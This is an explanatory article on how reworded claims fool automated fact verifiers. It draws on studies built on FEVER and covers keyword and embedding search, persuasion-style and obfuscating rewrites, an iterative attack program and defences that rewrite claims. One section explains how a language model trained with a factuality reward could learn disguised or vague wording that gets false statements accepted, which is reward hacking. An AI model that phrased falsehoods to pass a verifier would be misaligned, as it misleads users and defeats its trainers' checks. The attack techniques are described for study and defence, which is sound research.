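# Adversarial wording against retrieval-based and language-model-judge fact verifiers

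## How a fact verifier reaches a verdict, and where wording enters

An automated fact verifier is software that takes a factual statement, searches for evidence about it and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the statement. Computer scientists first built verifiers to help journalists and online platforms, because false information spreads faster than people can check it by hand. Developers of language models can now also use verifiers in training, to check a model's answers and reward the model for statements that pass.

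Both uses depend on the verifier giving a statement the same verdict however it is phrased, which it often fails to do. A verifier that rejects a false statement in plain words may accept it when it is reworded, even though the evidence is unchanged. Phrasing with this effect is called adversarial wording. The term suggests a person who sets out to deceive, and most of the published experiments do involve one. But a language model could also learn such phrasing during training, without anyone intending it, because it earns a better score. Showing that this happens requires different evidence from showing that a determined attacker can fool a verifier.

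### One false claim on its way to a verdict

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark that most of this research relies on. It contains 185,445 short claims, which are statements that can be checked as true or false against evidence. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of roughly 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information in Wikipedia to decide. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label, known as gold evidence. Experimenters can give a verifier this evidence directly to test it without the search step.

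FEVER includes the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The film dates from 2007, so the correct label is "refuted", even though only the year is wrong.

FEVER presents this claim as a separate sentence, but in a language model's answer it would more likely be part of a paragraph about, say, Adam Sandler's serious roles. A verifier for such answers therefore starts with claim extraction, which turns the whole answer into a list of short statements that make sense alone. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, does this. From an answer about treating a fever at home, for example, it extracts the claim that "bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever". A sentence with nothing checkable yields no claim. Wording already matters at this step, because the verifier never checks a statement that extraction misses.

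The verifier then uses the extracted claim as a search query, either word for word or after a language model has rephrased it. A component called the retriever runs the search and returns a short ranked list of pages or sentences. A keyword retriever ranks texts by the words they share with the query, with rare words counting for more. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every text in the collection into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about the same thing. It returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's, so it can match "movie" to "film", which pure keyword search cannot. For the claim about *Reign Over Me*, either kind ought to find the right Wikipedia page because the title is so distinctive.

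Evidence against other false claims is harder to find. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't contain the word "Hawaiian". The retriever searches using only the words in the claim, and when the claim is false, some of those words lead the search to the wrong text.

A model then compares the claim with the retrieved text and returns a verdict. This can be an entailment verifier, which is trained on many labelled pairs to classify whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. It can also be a language-model judge, which is a general-purpose language model given an instruction in ordinary language to return a verdict or a score. The prompts in *MedScore* include one for judging whether a supplied passage entails the claim, and another with no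 passage and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. For *Reign Over Me*, the passage would give the judge the date 2007. Without it, the verdict would depend on whatever the model knows about the film.

*ReAct* (2022) tested a system of this type on the benchmark claim. Its language model alternates between written reasoning and search commands. With both available, the model found the date 2007 and refuted the claim. With only one of the two, it wrongly answered that the evidence supports the claim. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a 2022 model could get a plainly worded claim wrong even when nobody was attacking it.

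The verdict also depends on exactly what the claim asserts. Under the FEVER annotation guidelines, a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Evidence that gives 2007 as a production year does contradict a claim that gives a different year, but whether it contradicts a vaguer claim, such as "around the end of the decade", is a matter of judgement.

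So the claim's wording can affect how the claim is extracted, what evidence the search retrieves, and how the claim is judged against that evidence. Unusual phrasing can cause errors at one or more of these stages.

FEVER is convenient for testing but has some known defects. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which presents a rival dataset built through a game, lists FEVER claims such as "The Shining was directed" and notes that many come from the first line of a Wikipedia article. FEVER claims are also short, averaging about 9.4 words, so error rates measured on them may not apply to the long, qualified sentences that language models tend to write.

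### Attacks on the claim, the evidence or both

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 published attacks on fact verifiers and sorts them by what the attacker changes. In 38 of them, the attacker rewords a claim or writes a new one and leaves the evidence collection unchanged. In 13, the attacker tampers with the evidence. In the other two, the attacker changes both the claim and the evidence.

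Tampering with evidence can greatly reduce a verifier's accuracy. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) tested two attacks on KGAT, a verifier built on the language model BERT. The first added at most two machine-written sentences per claim to the evidence collection, to support false claims, and left the genuine evidence in place. The share of false claims that KGAT correctly refuted fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. The second replaced genuine evidence with text that omitted the relevant facts, and KGAT's accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0% to 29.9%. This second attack worked only when the attacker could overwrite the original sentences; adding altered copies beside them hardly changed accuracy.

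Attacks that change both the claim and the evidence are closer to diagnostic tests. A tester might pair the 2010 claim about *Reign Over Me* with an invented passage that also gives 2010, making "supported" the right answer. A verifier that has learned to distrust certain kinds of claim, whatever the evidence, will get this wrong. Liu and colleagues report one such test from 2019, in which accuracy dropped by more than 20 points to below 60%.

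Only the rewording of claims is relevant to a language model in training, because the model writes answers but cannot edit Wikipedia or choose what the search index contains. The figures for planted evidence therefore don't measure what it could learn to exploit. Rewording is also the kind of attack with the most variants, and by the survey's count, published defences address only 10 of the 38 claim attacks.

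Organised attacks of this sort began in 2019. In March, Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, applied 65 hand-written rules to FEVER claims while keeping the evidence fixed. One rule turned "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". The accuracy of six verifiers fell by between 11 and 29 points. Only 23 of the rules kept the meaning, though. The other 42 negated the claim and reversed its label, which tests something other than sensitivity to phrasing. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition later that year that used this work as its baseline. "Builders" submitted verifiers, "breakers" submitted up to 1,000 claims meant to fool them, and "fixers" tried to correct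 the weaknesses those claims exposed. The most potent qualifying entry came from a team called TMLab, which had fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write claims from the text of two linked Wikipedia pages. People still had to label these claims and attach the evidence. By January 2026, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, could instruct a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite each existing claim in a named persuasive style, and have a person check a sample.

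### Counting the errors that matter

The 2019 competition ranked attacks by "potency", which was the average shortfall of all the verifiers from a perfect score, scaled down by the share of the attacker's claims that were ungrammatical or mislabelled. A verifier earned credit for a supported or refuted claim only if it returned both the right label and the right evidence. This suits a competition, but it does not separate wrong labels from failures to find the evidence. TMLab also entered a handful of paraphrased sentences, nine of which counted as valid, and no verifier scored a point on them. The verifiers gave the correct label about 43% of the time but failed to find the right evidence.

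Attack success rate is narrower. It is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after rewording. In the notation of Leite and colleagues, slightly adapted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here *C* is the set of claims that the verifier judges correctly in their original wording, *x′ᵢ* is the reworded version of claim *i*, *ŷ* is the verifier's verdict on it, and *yᵢ* is the true label. The bracket equals 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a verifier judges 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and rewording flips 90 of those 900 verdicts, the attack success rate is 10%, because the 100 claims it originally misjudged are excluded. The rate is meaningful only if each rewording is valid, meaning that it still asserts the original proposition. Otherwise the verifier may be right to change its verdict.

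A single rate still mixes two opposite errors. If *C* contains only false claims, the formula gives the rate at which the verifier now accepts them, and if *C* contains only true claims, it gives the rate at which the verifier now rejects them. Leite and colleagues call these errors evasion and sabotage, respectively, and report them separately for RoBERTa-base, an entailment verifier built on a language model from 2019. They tested 15 persuasive styles on FEVER and on FEVEROUS, a related benchmark with longer claims and more evidence for each.

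| Error after rewording | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted, average over styles | 30.6% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| False claim accepted, worst style for each claim | 99.6% | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| True claim rejected, average over styles | 21.7% | 39.2% | 44.9% |
| True claim rejected, worst style for each claim | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

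Gold evidence makes the verifier much less likely to accept a persuasively worded false claim, but more likely to reject a true one. Leite and colleagues suggest that persuasive phrasing makes a claim match the evidence less closely, and that the model mostly treats a poor match as a sign of falsehood. Averaged over styles, most of the errors that rewording causes on FEVER with gold evidence are therefore true claims that the verifier wrongly rejects. Pooling both kinds of error gives an attack success rate of about 23%, more than three times the rate of false acceptance.

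The paper also tests verifiers made from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their overall accuracy fell by similar amounts, but the paper does not break those results down by direction in the same way. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### What changes when the verifier hands out rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more of what scores well. The language model being trained is called the policy. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular version introduced in 2024 by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, the policy writes several answers to the same question and a scoring program rates each one. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The procedure doesn't record why an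 answer scored well, so if the higher-scoring answers differ from the others in phrasing as well as content, the adjustment favours their phrasing too.

A factuality reward scores an answer using a verifier's verdicts on its claims. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the question of when *Reign Over Me* came out. The verifier accepts one that gives 2007 in plain words and rejects one that gives 2010 in plain words. It also makes two mistakes, rejecting an answer that gives 2007 because the sentence is so ornate and accepting one that gives 2010 in wording that disguises the error. If acceptance scores one and rejection scores zero, the plain true answer and the disguised false one both score above the average and earn the same credit. The ornate true answer scores below the average, as does the plain false one, so training makes ornate sentences like it rarer.

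When a verifier wrongly rejects a true statement, the score falls, and training steers the policy away from the wording that caused the rejection. This can do harm, for instance by discouraging true statements in any but the most conventional phrasing, but the policy can't raise its score through such errors. By contrast, a false acceptance raises the score of an untrue answer, so training can reinforce the wording that produced it. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

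For this reason, an attack study that counts errors in both directions overstates what training could exploit. In the experiment by Leite and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER with gold evidence fell from 94.3% to an average of 76.4% across the persuasive styles, but most of that loss came from rejecting true claims. A policy could be rewarded only for the 7.0% of false claims that the verifier accepted.

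However, 7.0% may underestimate the exploitable share for this verifier. It describes an attacker who picks a style blindly, while a policy gets feedback from the verifier at every step of training. The 75.9% describes an attacker who can try all 15 versions of a claim against the verifier and keep the one that does best. A policy cannot search afresh for each claim like this, since it has to learn habits of phrasing that work across many questions. The exploitable share is probably somewhere between the two figures. Even that would measure only the opportunity for exploitation, because every rewording in the experiment came from a model instructed to use a particular style. A policy would have to produce the wording by itself before any reward could reinforce it. An exploit that arises in training without anyone suggesting, demonstrating or planting it is an unprompted discovery.

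A verifier can also conclude that the evidence does not settle the claim, which is common when a search finds nothing useful. Whether a policy benefits from this verdict depends on how the reward scores it. The own-knowledge prompt in *MedScore* instructs the judge to answer "False" whenever it lacks enough context or cannot verify the claim. If a factuality reward followed the same rule, a policy would gain no reward from wording that only made the search fail, unless the search returned something that looked like support.

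## Wording that makes search miss evidence or return misleading evidence

Rewording a claim can cause the retriever to find nothing relevant, or to find text that appears to support the claim. The second failure is more dangerous in training, but both result from how retrievers rank text.

### How keyword search loses the right page

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, give it in this form for a query *q* and a document *d*:

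$$\text{BM25}(d,q) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\overline{dl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is high for words found in few documents and low for words found in most. The count of word *t* in the document is *f*, and |*d*| is the document's length, which is divided by the average length in the collection. The constants *k₁* and *b* are usually near 1.5 and 0.75. *k₁* limits the benefit of repetition. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two multiply it by about 1.43, and no number of occurrences can multiply it by more than 2.5. *b* penalises long documents because they match more words by chance.

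FEVER contains the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. An attacker could replace the title with a description: "The American film in which Sandler plays a man widowed on 9/11 dates from 2010." This rewrite is valid because it still gives the wrong year for the same film. Suppose the film's page describes the character as having lost his family on September 11, without using "widowed" or "9/11". The collection also has a page for *Grown Ups*, a 2010 Adam Sandler comedy. The table uses invented weights, omits very common words, and treats both pages as having average length and containing each matching word once. A page's score is therefore the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the claim.

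| Word | Invented weight | On the *Reign Over Me* page? | On the *Grown Ups* page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reign | 7 | yes | no |
| American | 1 | yes | yes |
| film | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2010 | 3 | no | yes |
| Sandler | 5 | yes | yes |
| widowed | 6 | no | no |
| 9/11 | 6 | no | no |
| **Score for the original claim** | | **9** | **5** |
| **Score for the reworded claim** | | **7** | **10** |

The right page drops below *Grown Ups* and ties with the page of every other American film that mentions Sandler. A verifier that reads only the top five results may miss the right page, but it will read the one for *Grown Ups*, a 2010 American film with Sandler, which fits most of the false claim.

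Ordinary chatty phrasing can have a similar effect. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote FEVER claims as conversation. They trained a language model on dialogues about Wikipedia topics, had it write hundreds of versions of each claim, and filtered out versions that dropped names or failed an automatic check of meaning. For example, "Firefox is a desktop browser" became "Yes, I use something called firefox for my desktop browser." A retriever that matches words from the claim to Wikipedia pages found 90.0% of the right documents for the original claims, but only 72.2% for the chatty versions. Filler words led it to retrieve pages about a band called Yes and a novel called *There There*.

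Rewriting the claims lowered the accuracy of one of Kim and colleagues' best verifiers from 73.8% to 60.9%. Search accounts for only part of this drop, because accuracy still fell from 77.5% to 67.7% when they supplied the gold evidence. Some rewrites may also have blurred the claim. In a sample, human raters who saw the gold evidence chose the intended label for 82% of the rewrites, compared with 96% of the original claims, although annotators later checked the supported and refuted claims in the test set.

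### Embedding search and queries written by a language model

An embedding retriever represents the query and the document as vectors, or lists of numbers, and typically scores the document by their dot product, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. No word has a fixed weight, so removing one from the query doesn't lower the score by a set amount. If the network has learned to associate a film's description with its title, it can find the film's page from the description alone. It can also learn that filler such as "you know" is irrelevant to the topic.

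In the experiment with chatty claims, document recall for DPR, an embedding retriever, fell from 84.0% to 79.6%, a much smaller drop than the keyword retriever's. However, Kim and colleagues had retrained their systems on chatty claims before the test. The result shows that an embedding retriever can learn to ignore a style it has seen in training, but it is weaker evidence about how the retriever would handle an unfamiliar style.

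*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa et al., 2025) tested BM25 and eleven embedding models on a related task, matching social media posts to existing fact-checks. GPT-4o reworded the posts, and a second GPT-4o prompt rejected rewordings to which the same fact-check no longer applied. Scores out of 100 measure how high the right fact-check ranks in the first 20 results. When GPT-4o replaced every name in a post, BM25 lost 12.4 points searching short summaries and 19.2 searching full articles. NV-Embed-v2, a strong and much larger embedding model, lost only 0.3 points on the summaries but 13.0 on the articles. Some replacements changed the claim itself rather than substituting a description for the name, such as turning "a Harvard study" into "an Oxford study".

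The same experiment also tested posts that GPT-4o had only rephrased, and these changed BM25's score by less than three points in either direction. So a policy that only paraphrased would probably not mislead the search much. Changes to names, spelling or dialect caused the larger losses. Magomere and colleagues also added a reranker, a slower model that re-sorts the first 50 results. It recovered part of the loss, but it cannot recover a document that the first search left out.

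Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. On biomedical claims written by experts, Usmanova and colleagues found that a system using embeddings put 73% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results, compared with 21% for BM25, a keyword method. On real claims checked against web pages, TF-IDF, a simpler keyword method, scored 12.6%, while the same embedding system scored 7.5%. All the methods did badly on climate claims from social media, which share very few words with the scientific abstracts needed to check them.

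A language model that writes the query can fix the problem in the worked example by identifying the film and putting *Reign Over Me* back into the query. But it can also add errors. If it doesn't identify the film, it will probably search for the description, and if it drops a qualification, it will search for evidence about a different claim. Usmanova and colleagues tested an agent that could keep searching until it judged the evidence sufficient. On the web claims, it did better than a single search but was still far less accurate than verification with gold evidence.

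### When the results seem to agree with a false claim

A leading query, such as "aspartame is safe", presupposes an answer. A verifier often builds its query from the claim it is checking, so a false claim can itself become a leading query. Such a query might return mostly pages that agree with it.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset of disputed questions for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-3.5 write a "yes" statement and a "no" statement for each question, then searched Google for both. The two searches returned many of the same pages, and searches for "aspartame is safe" still found pages arguing that it is unsafe. Leading queries on a well-known controversy therefore still returned opposing evidence. They may not do so for an obscure falsehood, because the only pages that mention it may be those that repeat it.

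In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues tested what happens after the search. They gave a language model one paragraph for each side of a question and recorded which side its answer took. The answer agreed more often with paragraphs that were more similar to the question, except with GPT-4. Adding a sentence that announced the question as the paragraph's topic made the answer agree with that paragraph considerably more often. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or made agreement less frequent. The experiment changed only the paragraphs, not the question, so it did not test reworded claims. But similarity depends on both texts, so a claim phrased like the pages that repeat it might give those pages the same advantage. The models used, such as LLaMA-2 Chat and the first Claude Instant, are now several generations old.

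Copying a claim's wording can also help the verifier. If a professional fact-checker has already debunked the exact sentence, a search for that sentence may find the fact-check.

Bad search results can make a verifier less accurate than having no search results. Usmanova and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models with and without pages found by BM25. On the social media climate claims, the retrieved text lowered accuracy by 24.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19.4 for the 70-billion one. On the web claims, it raised accuracy by 21.6 and 6.8 points. A newer commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. Nobody was attacking these systems, and the claims contain clues to their labels, which inflates accuracy without evidence. The figures also don't show how many of the extra errors were false claims accepted and how many were true claims rejected.

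*OpenFactCheck* (2024) compares automatic checkers on three datasets and finds them consistently worse at spotting false claims than at confirming true ones. It conjectures that searches for false claims tend to return invalid evidence, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of search.

### How verifiers treat missing evidence

A verifier whose only labels are "true" and "false" must choose one even when the search finds nothing useful. Its instructions may specify which to choose, as in the *MedScore* prompt, but a language-model judge may also rely on what it learned in training.

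Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SUCEA*, suspected this fallback in their tests on 200 claims from *Fool Me Twice*, where players write claims to deceive other players. A TF-IDF search found at least one piece of gold evidence, meaning evidence picked by annotators, in its top ten results for only 23.5% of the claims. Llama-3.1-70B nevertheless labelled 61.5% of all the claims correctly. About half the claims were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%, and some passages outside the gold set may also have been useful. Still, the model evidently reached many of its correct verdicts without the gold evidence.

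With an embedding retriever, the same model correctly refuted 79.4% of the false claims but accepted only 52.4% of the true ones, the opposite of the pattern in *OpenFactCheck*. The direction of error evidently depends on the verifier and the claims, so a low search score does not show whether the verifier is accepting false claims. If "not enough information" verdicts earn no reward, a policy could not gain reward from most of the errors of a verifier like this one. The verifier may also have labeled some of the 20.6% of false claims it failed to refute "not enough information", so the share it accepted could be below 20.6%.

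### An attack that keeps rewriting until the verdict changes

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, early 2026) provides the most direct test of reworded claims against verifiers that search the web. The program rewrites a claim repeatedly, using a verifier's verdicts as feedback, but cannot alter any web page or access the verifier's internal workings.

The program draws on three families of rewording:

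- **Misdirecting the search.** The rewrite uses rarer synonyms, refers to people or things indirectly, adds background that doesn't matter, or scatters the key terms across the sentence.
- **Disrupting the reasoning.** It adds true but irrelevant statements, nested clauses, speculative phrasing or double negatives.
- **Adding steps.** It turns a simple fact into a chain of relations, so that the verifier has to identify one thing before it can look up another.

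GPT-4o rewrites the claim in one of these styles. A stand-in verifier, GPT-4o-search-preview, then checks the rewrite, and a second copy of GPT-4o examines how the verdict and explanation have changed. A separate module, the semantic guard, tests whether the meaning is still the same. It requires a similarity score of at least 0.85, and an entailment model must find that the original and the rewrite imply each other. A planner uses these results to decide whether to stop, refine the wording or switch to another style. The loop runs at most ten times per claim.

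For the final count, Ou and colleagues loosened their test of whether a rewrite kept the claim's meaning. They required a similarity of only 0.7 and no outright contradiction, and had people check the rewrites that met only this looser standard. They then gave the rewritten claims to three verifiers that had not been used in the rewriting: HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller questions; LEMMA, which generates several search queries; and DEFAME, which chooses its search tools as it goes. The test set contained 1,642 claims, roughly half of them true, and left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information".

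| Verifier | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-search-preview (stand-in) | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% |

An accuracy of 53.7% is little better than guessing on a test set split almost evenly between true and false claims. Simpler attacks that swapped letters or misspelled words were much less effective, and the best succeeded against DEFAME 8.9% of the time.

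Removing the semantic guard barely changed how often the program flipped the stand-in's verdicts, but fewer of the flips were valid. With the guard, 42.1% of verdicts flipped and 36.6% counted as valid successes. Without it, 43.3% flipped but only 23.1% counted as valid, because nearly half of the flips came from rewrites that no longer passed the test of meaning. A factuality reward has no such guard unless someone adds one, so a policy might raise its score by drifting to a different claim, which is a separate problem from disguising a false one.

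Some of the fall in accuracy may have occurred because rewording kept the verifier from finding a published fact-check. Ou and colleagues note that GPT-4o-search-preview can often find one containing the original claim and its verdict, so part of its 90.5% accuracy measures its ability to look up an answer. They say this only about the stand-in, but the other three systems also search the open web and may have had the same advantage. A policy in training would mostly write new sentences that no fact-checker has published a verdict on, so its verifier would start without this advantage and have less accuracy to lose when claims are reworded.

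These attack success rates also combine two kinds of error, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. For two of the verifiers, each error can be roughly estimated from the published precision (the share of claims labelled positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive claims labelled positive). If "positive" means true, the stand-in's false acceptances rose from about 4% of false claims to 25%, and its wrongful rejections rose from about 15% of true claims to 60%. For HiSS, false acceptances rose from about 17% to 36% and wrongful rejections from 29% to 40%. If "positive" means false, the figures for the two errors swap. DEFAME's published figures are not consistent with measurements of a single class, so they give no reliable estimate of how many false claims it accepted.

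The overall results also don't show how much of the damage happened during search, because they pool all three families, two of which aim wholly or partly at the reasoning that follows. When an attack succeeded, the verifier's explanation usually differed more from its original explanation than when the attack failed, but either bad evidence or bad reasoning could cause this. Even so, rewording alone clearly hurt verifiers that write their own queries, and claims prepared against one system worked on others. The three target verifiers gave no feedback during rewriting, so a program that could practise on them directly might do better.

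### Rewriting the claim before searching

A verifier can try to reverse rewording that hides a claim from a search. In the SUCEA method, a language model splits the claim into short statements that make sense alone and runs a search for each. It then edits each statement using the results, searches again, and keeps the most relevant passages from all the searches.

For example, one *Fool Me Twice* claim describes *Sons and Lovers* as its author's third novel without naming the author. An initial search finds a passage naming D. H. Lawrence. A second search, with his name added to the claim, finds a passage that calls the book his third published novel.

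The editing instructions also tell the model to correct factual mistakes. If the verifier then judged the edited statement, it could correct a false claim and approve the correction. SUCEA avoids this because it uses the edited statement only to search, then judges the original claim. For *Reign Over Me*, the query might contain the right year, but the verifier would still have to decide whether the evidence supports 2010.

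Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a single search on the same 200 claims, using TF-IDF and an embedding retriever called Contriever:

| Retriever and language model | Correct verdicts, before and after | Claims with gold evidence in the top ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, Llama-3.1-70B | 61.5% → 69.0% | 23.5% → 34.5% |
| TF-IDF, GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% → 68.5% | 23.5% → 33.5% |
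| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% → 73.5% | 47.5% → 51.0% |
| Contriever, GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% → 75.0% | 47.5% → 54.0% |

The sample is so small that these gains amount to between 14 and 16 more correct verdicts. They were somewhat larger than the gains from four rival methods, which mostly split claims without rewriting them. With Contriever and Llama, accuracy rose by more than twice as many points as the share of claims with gold evidence in the top ten results, so finding evidence for more claims cannot explain the whole improvement. Better ordering of the results may also have helped.

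With Llama and TF-IDF, editing helped only when the model saw search results first. The full method found gold evidence for 34.5% of the claims, compared with 28.5% for splitting without editing and 26.5% for editing without seeing search results first. Without those results, the model has to guess what is missing, and a wrong guess leads the search to the wrong documents.

Magomere and colleagues obtained a similar benefit more simply, by having GPT-4o rewrite each post in a standard form before the search. With a small embedding model, replacing names had reduced the ranking score from 0.76 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewriting restored it to 0.75. This requires an extra call to a large model for every claim.

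SUCEA still got at least a quarter of its verdicts wrong, and even with Contriever it found no gold evidence in the top ten results for nearly half the claims. In a sample of 50 failures, Liu, Zhao and colleagues identified three recurring causes. The model split a claim into pieces too small to search for, added facts from memory that misdirected the search, or put so much retrieved material into the edited statement that the query lost focus. The test claims came from people trying to fool one another. An attacker or a policy that received feedback from a verifier using SUCEA could look for wordings that cause these mistakes, but the experiments did not test this.

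## Vague and persuasive rewording, and whether the claim stays the same

Editing a claim before the search can restore a missing name only if the claim still contains enough detail to identify the person or thing. "The American film in which Sandler plays a man widowed on 9/11" has enough detail, but "A comedian's serious film from around the end of the decade" probably doesn't. Even with the right page, a verifier might be unsure whether the date 2007 contradicts "around the end of the decade". Vague wording can therefore make both the search and the verdict fail. It can also change what the sentence claims, in which case the verifier may be right to change its verdict.

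### An experiment with fifteen persuasion techniques

Leite and colleagues started from a catalogue of 23 persuasion techniques found in online news, including slogans, name-calling, appeals to popularity and "obfuscation" (deliberately vague wording). They had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite each test claim once with each technique, and instructed it to keep the factual content identical, add no new names or numbers, and stay within 20% of the original length.

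A trained annotator then checked 690 of the rewrites, 30 per technique, against the gold evidence without seeing the original claims. The annotator identified each rewrite's central factual assertion and marked it true, false or impossible to settle from the evidence. The researchers kept a technique only if more than 80% of its rewrites received the same label as the original claim, which ruled out eight techniques. Appeals to fear did worst, because 93% of those rewrites had become too subjective or unclear to check. Among the 15 remaining techniques, 90.2% of the rewrites kept their label, 1.6% reversed it and 8.2% could no longer be settled.

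The table shows how accurate three verifiers were with gold evidence, after training on the dataset in question. The worst technique for each claim is the one that makes the verifier most confident in the wrong answer.

| Verifier and dataset | Original claims | Random technique | Worst technique for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, FEVER | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
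| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa-base, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

When the verifiers had no evidence, the worst technique left none of them with an accuracy above 4.4%.

Ordinary rewording reduced accuracy much less. On FEVER with gold evidence, neutral paraphrases by the same Qwen model lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.3% to 91.2%, and chatty versions lowered it to 90.1%. Swapping in synonyms, the most harmful of the simple attacks, lowered it to 84.5%. So persuasion evidently had an effect beyond that of changing the words.

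On FEVEROUS, persuasive rewrites by Llama-3-8B caused almost exactly the same loss as those by Qwen. The researchers also tested a Llama-3-8B verifier that was prompted but not trained to fact-check, which is closer to how a developer might set up a language-model judge. With gold evidence on FEVER, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.1% under a random technique and to 15.3% under the worst. The study did not include a large commercial model.

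### Why vagueness did the most damage

The accuracy figures combine both kinds of error, but only false acceptance can teach a policy to assert falsehoods. RoBERTa's false acceptance rate on FEVER with gold evidence averages 7.0% but varies widely between techniques. For eight of the 15 techniques, the table shows the share of false claims that RoBERTa accepted with gold evidence. It also shows how much of the gold evidence dropped out of the top five search results on FEVER, in percentage points, for the keyword method BM25 and the embedding retriever Contriever.

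| Technique | Accepted, FEVER | Accepted, FEVEROUS | Evidence lost, BM25 | Evidence lost, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 38% | 15% | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Appeal to values | 11% | 4% | 27.1 | 11.6 |
| Flag waving | 10% | 6% | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Loaded language | 4% | 3% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Red herring | 1% | 1% | 14.2 | 2.7 |
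| Casting doubt | 1% | 3% | 12.4 | 1.8 |

To refute a claim, a verifier needs a detail in the evidence that conflicts with a detail in the claim. One FEVEROUS claim states that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate, while the evidence gives about 30. The vague version changes 50 days to "approximately one and a half months" and calls the bird only "the species". A month and a half still conflicts with 30 days, but the verifier now has to convert the units and decide how much leeway "approximately" allows. The verifier accepted this version. Retrieval would be even harder because the bird's name is gone.

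These two effects could compound each other. Leite and colleagues tested search and verdicts separately, so they did not measure how often a complete verifier accepts vague false claims. On FEVER, a version of RoBERTa trained to judge claims without evidence accepted 73% of the vague false claims, compared with 38% for the version that had gold evidence. If vague wording also keeps the search from finding the right page, a complete verifier's acceptance rate might move towards 73%. This is only a rough guide, because irrelevant evidence may affect a verifier differently from no evidence.

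A persuasive rewrite can repeat the true part of a false claim. For example, one false claim correctly calls the enzyme GZMB a serine protease, but denies that it does what serine proteases do. The persuasive version repeats "a serine protease" and keeps the denial. Leite and colleagues suggest that repeating the true part draws attention away from the false part. The repetition hardly hurts search results, because the rewrite contains mostly the same words as the original.

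Distractions and attacks on reputation rarely fooled the verifier once it had gold evidence. They bring in another topic or cast doubt on somebody's motives, but they leave the false name, date or number in the sentence, where the evidence can still contradict it. Across both datasets, RoBERTa accepted 1% to 4% of false claims reworded in these ways, compared with 8% to 31% without evidence. Length does not explain why some techniques worked better than others, because red herrings added about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per claim and were among the least effective, while obfuscation barely changed the length.

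Vagueness was also less effective on FEVEROUS than on FEVER. Leite and colleagues attribute this to FEVEROUS's richer evidence, with more than twice as many pieces of evidence per claim. FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, so a vague rewrite may leave more details for the evidence to contradict. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

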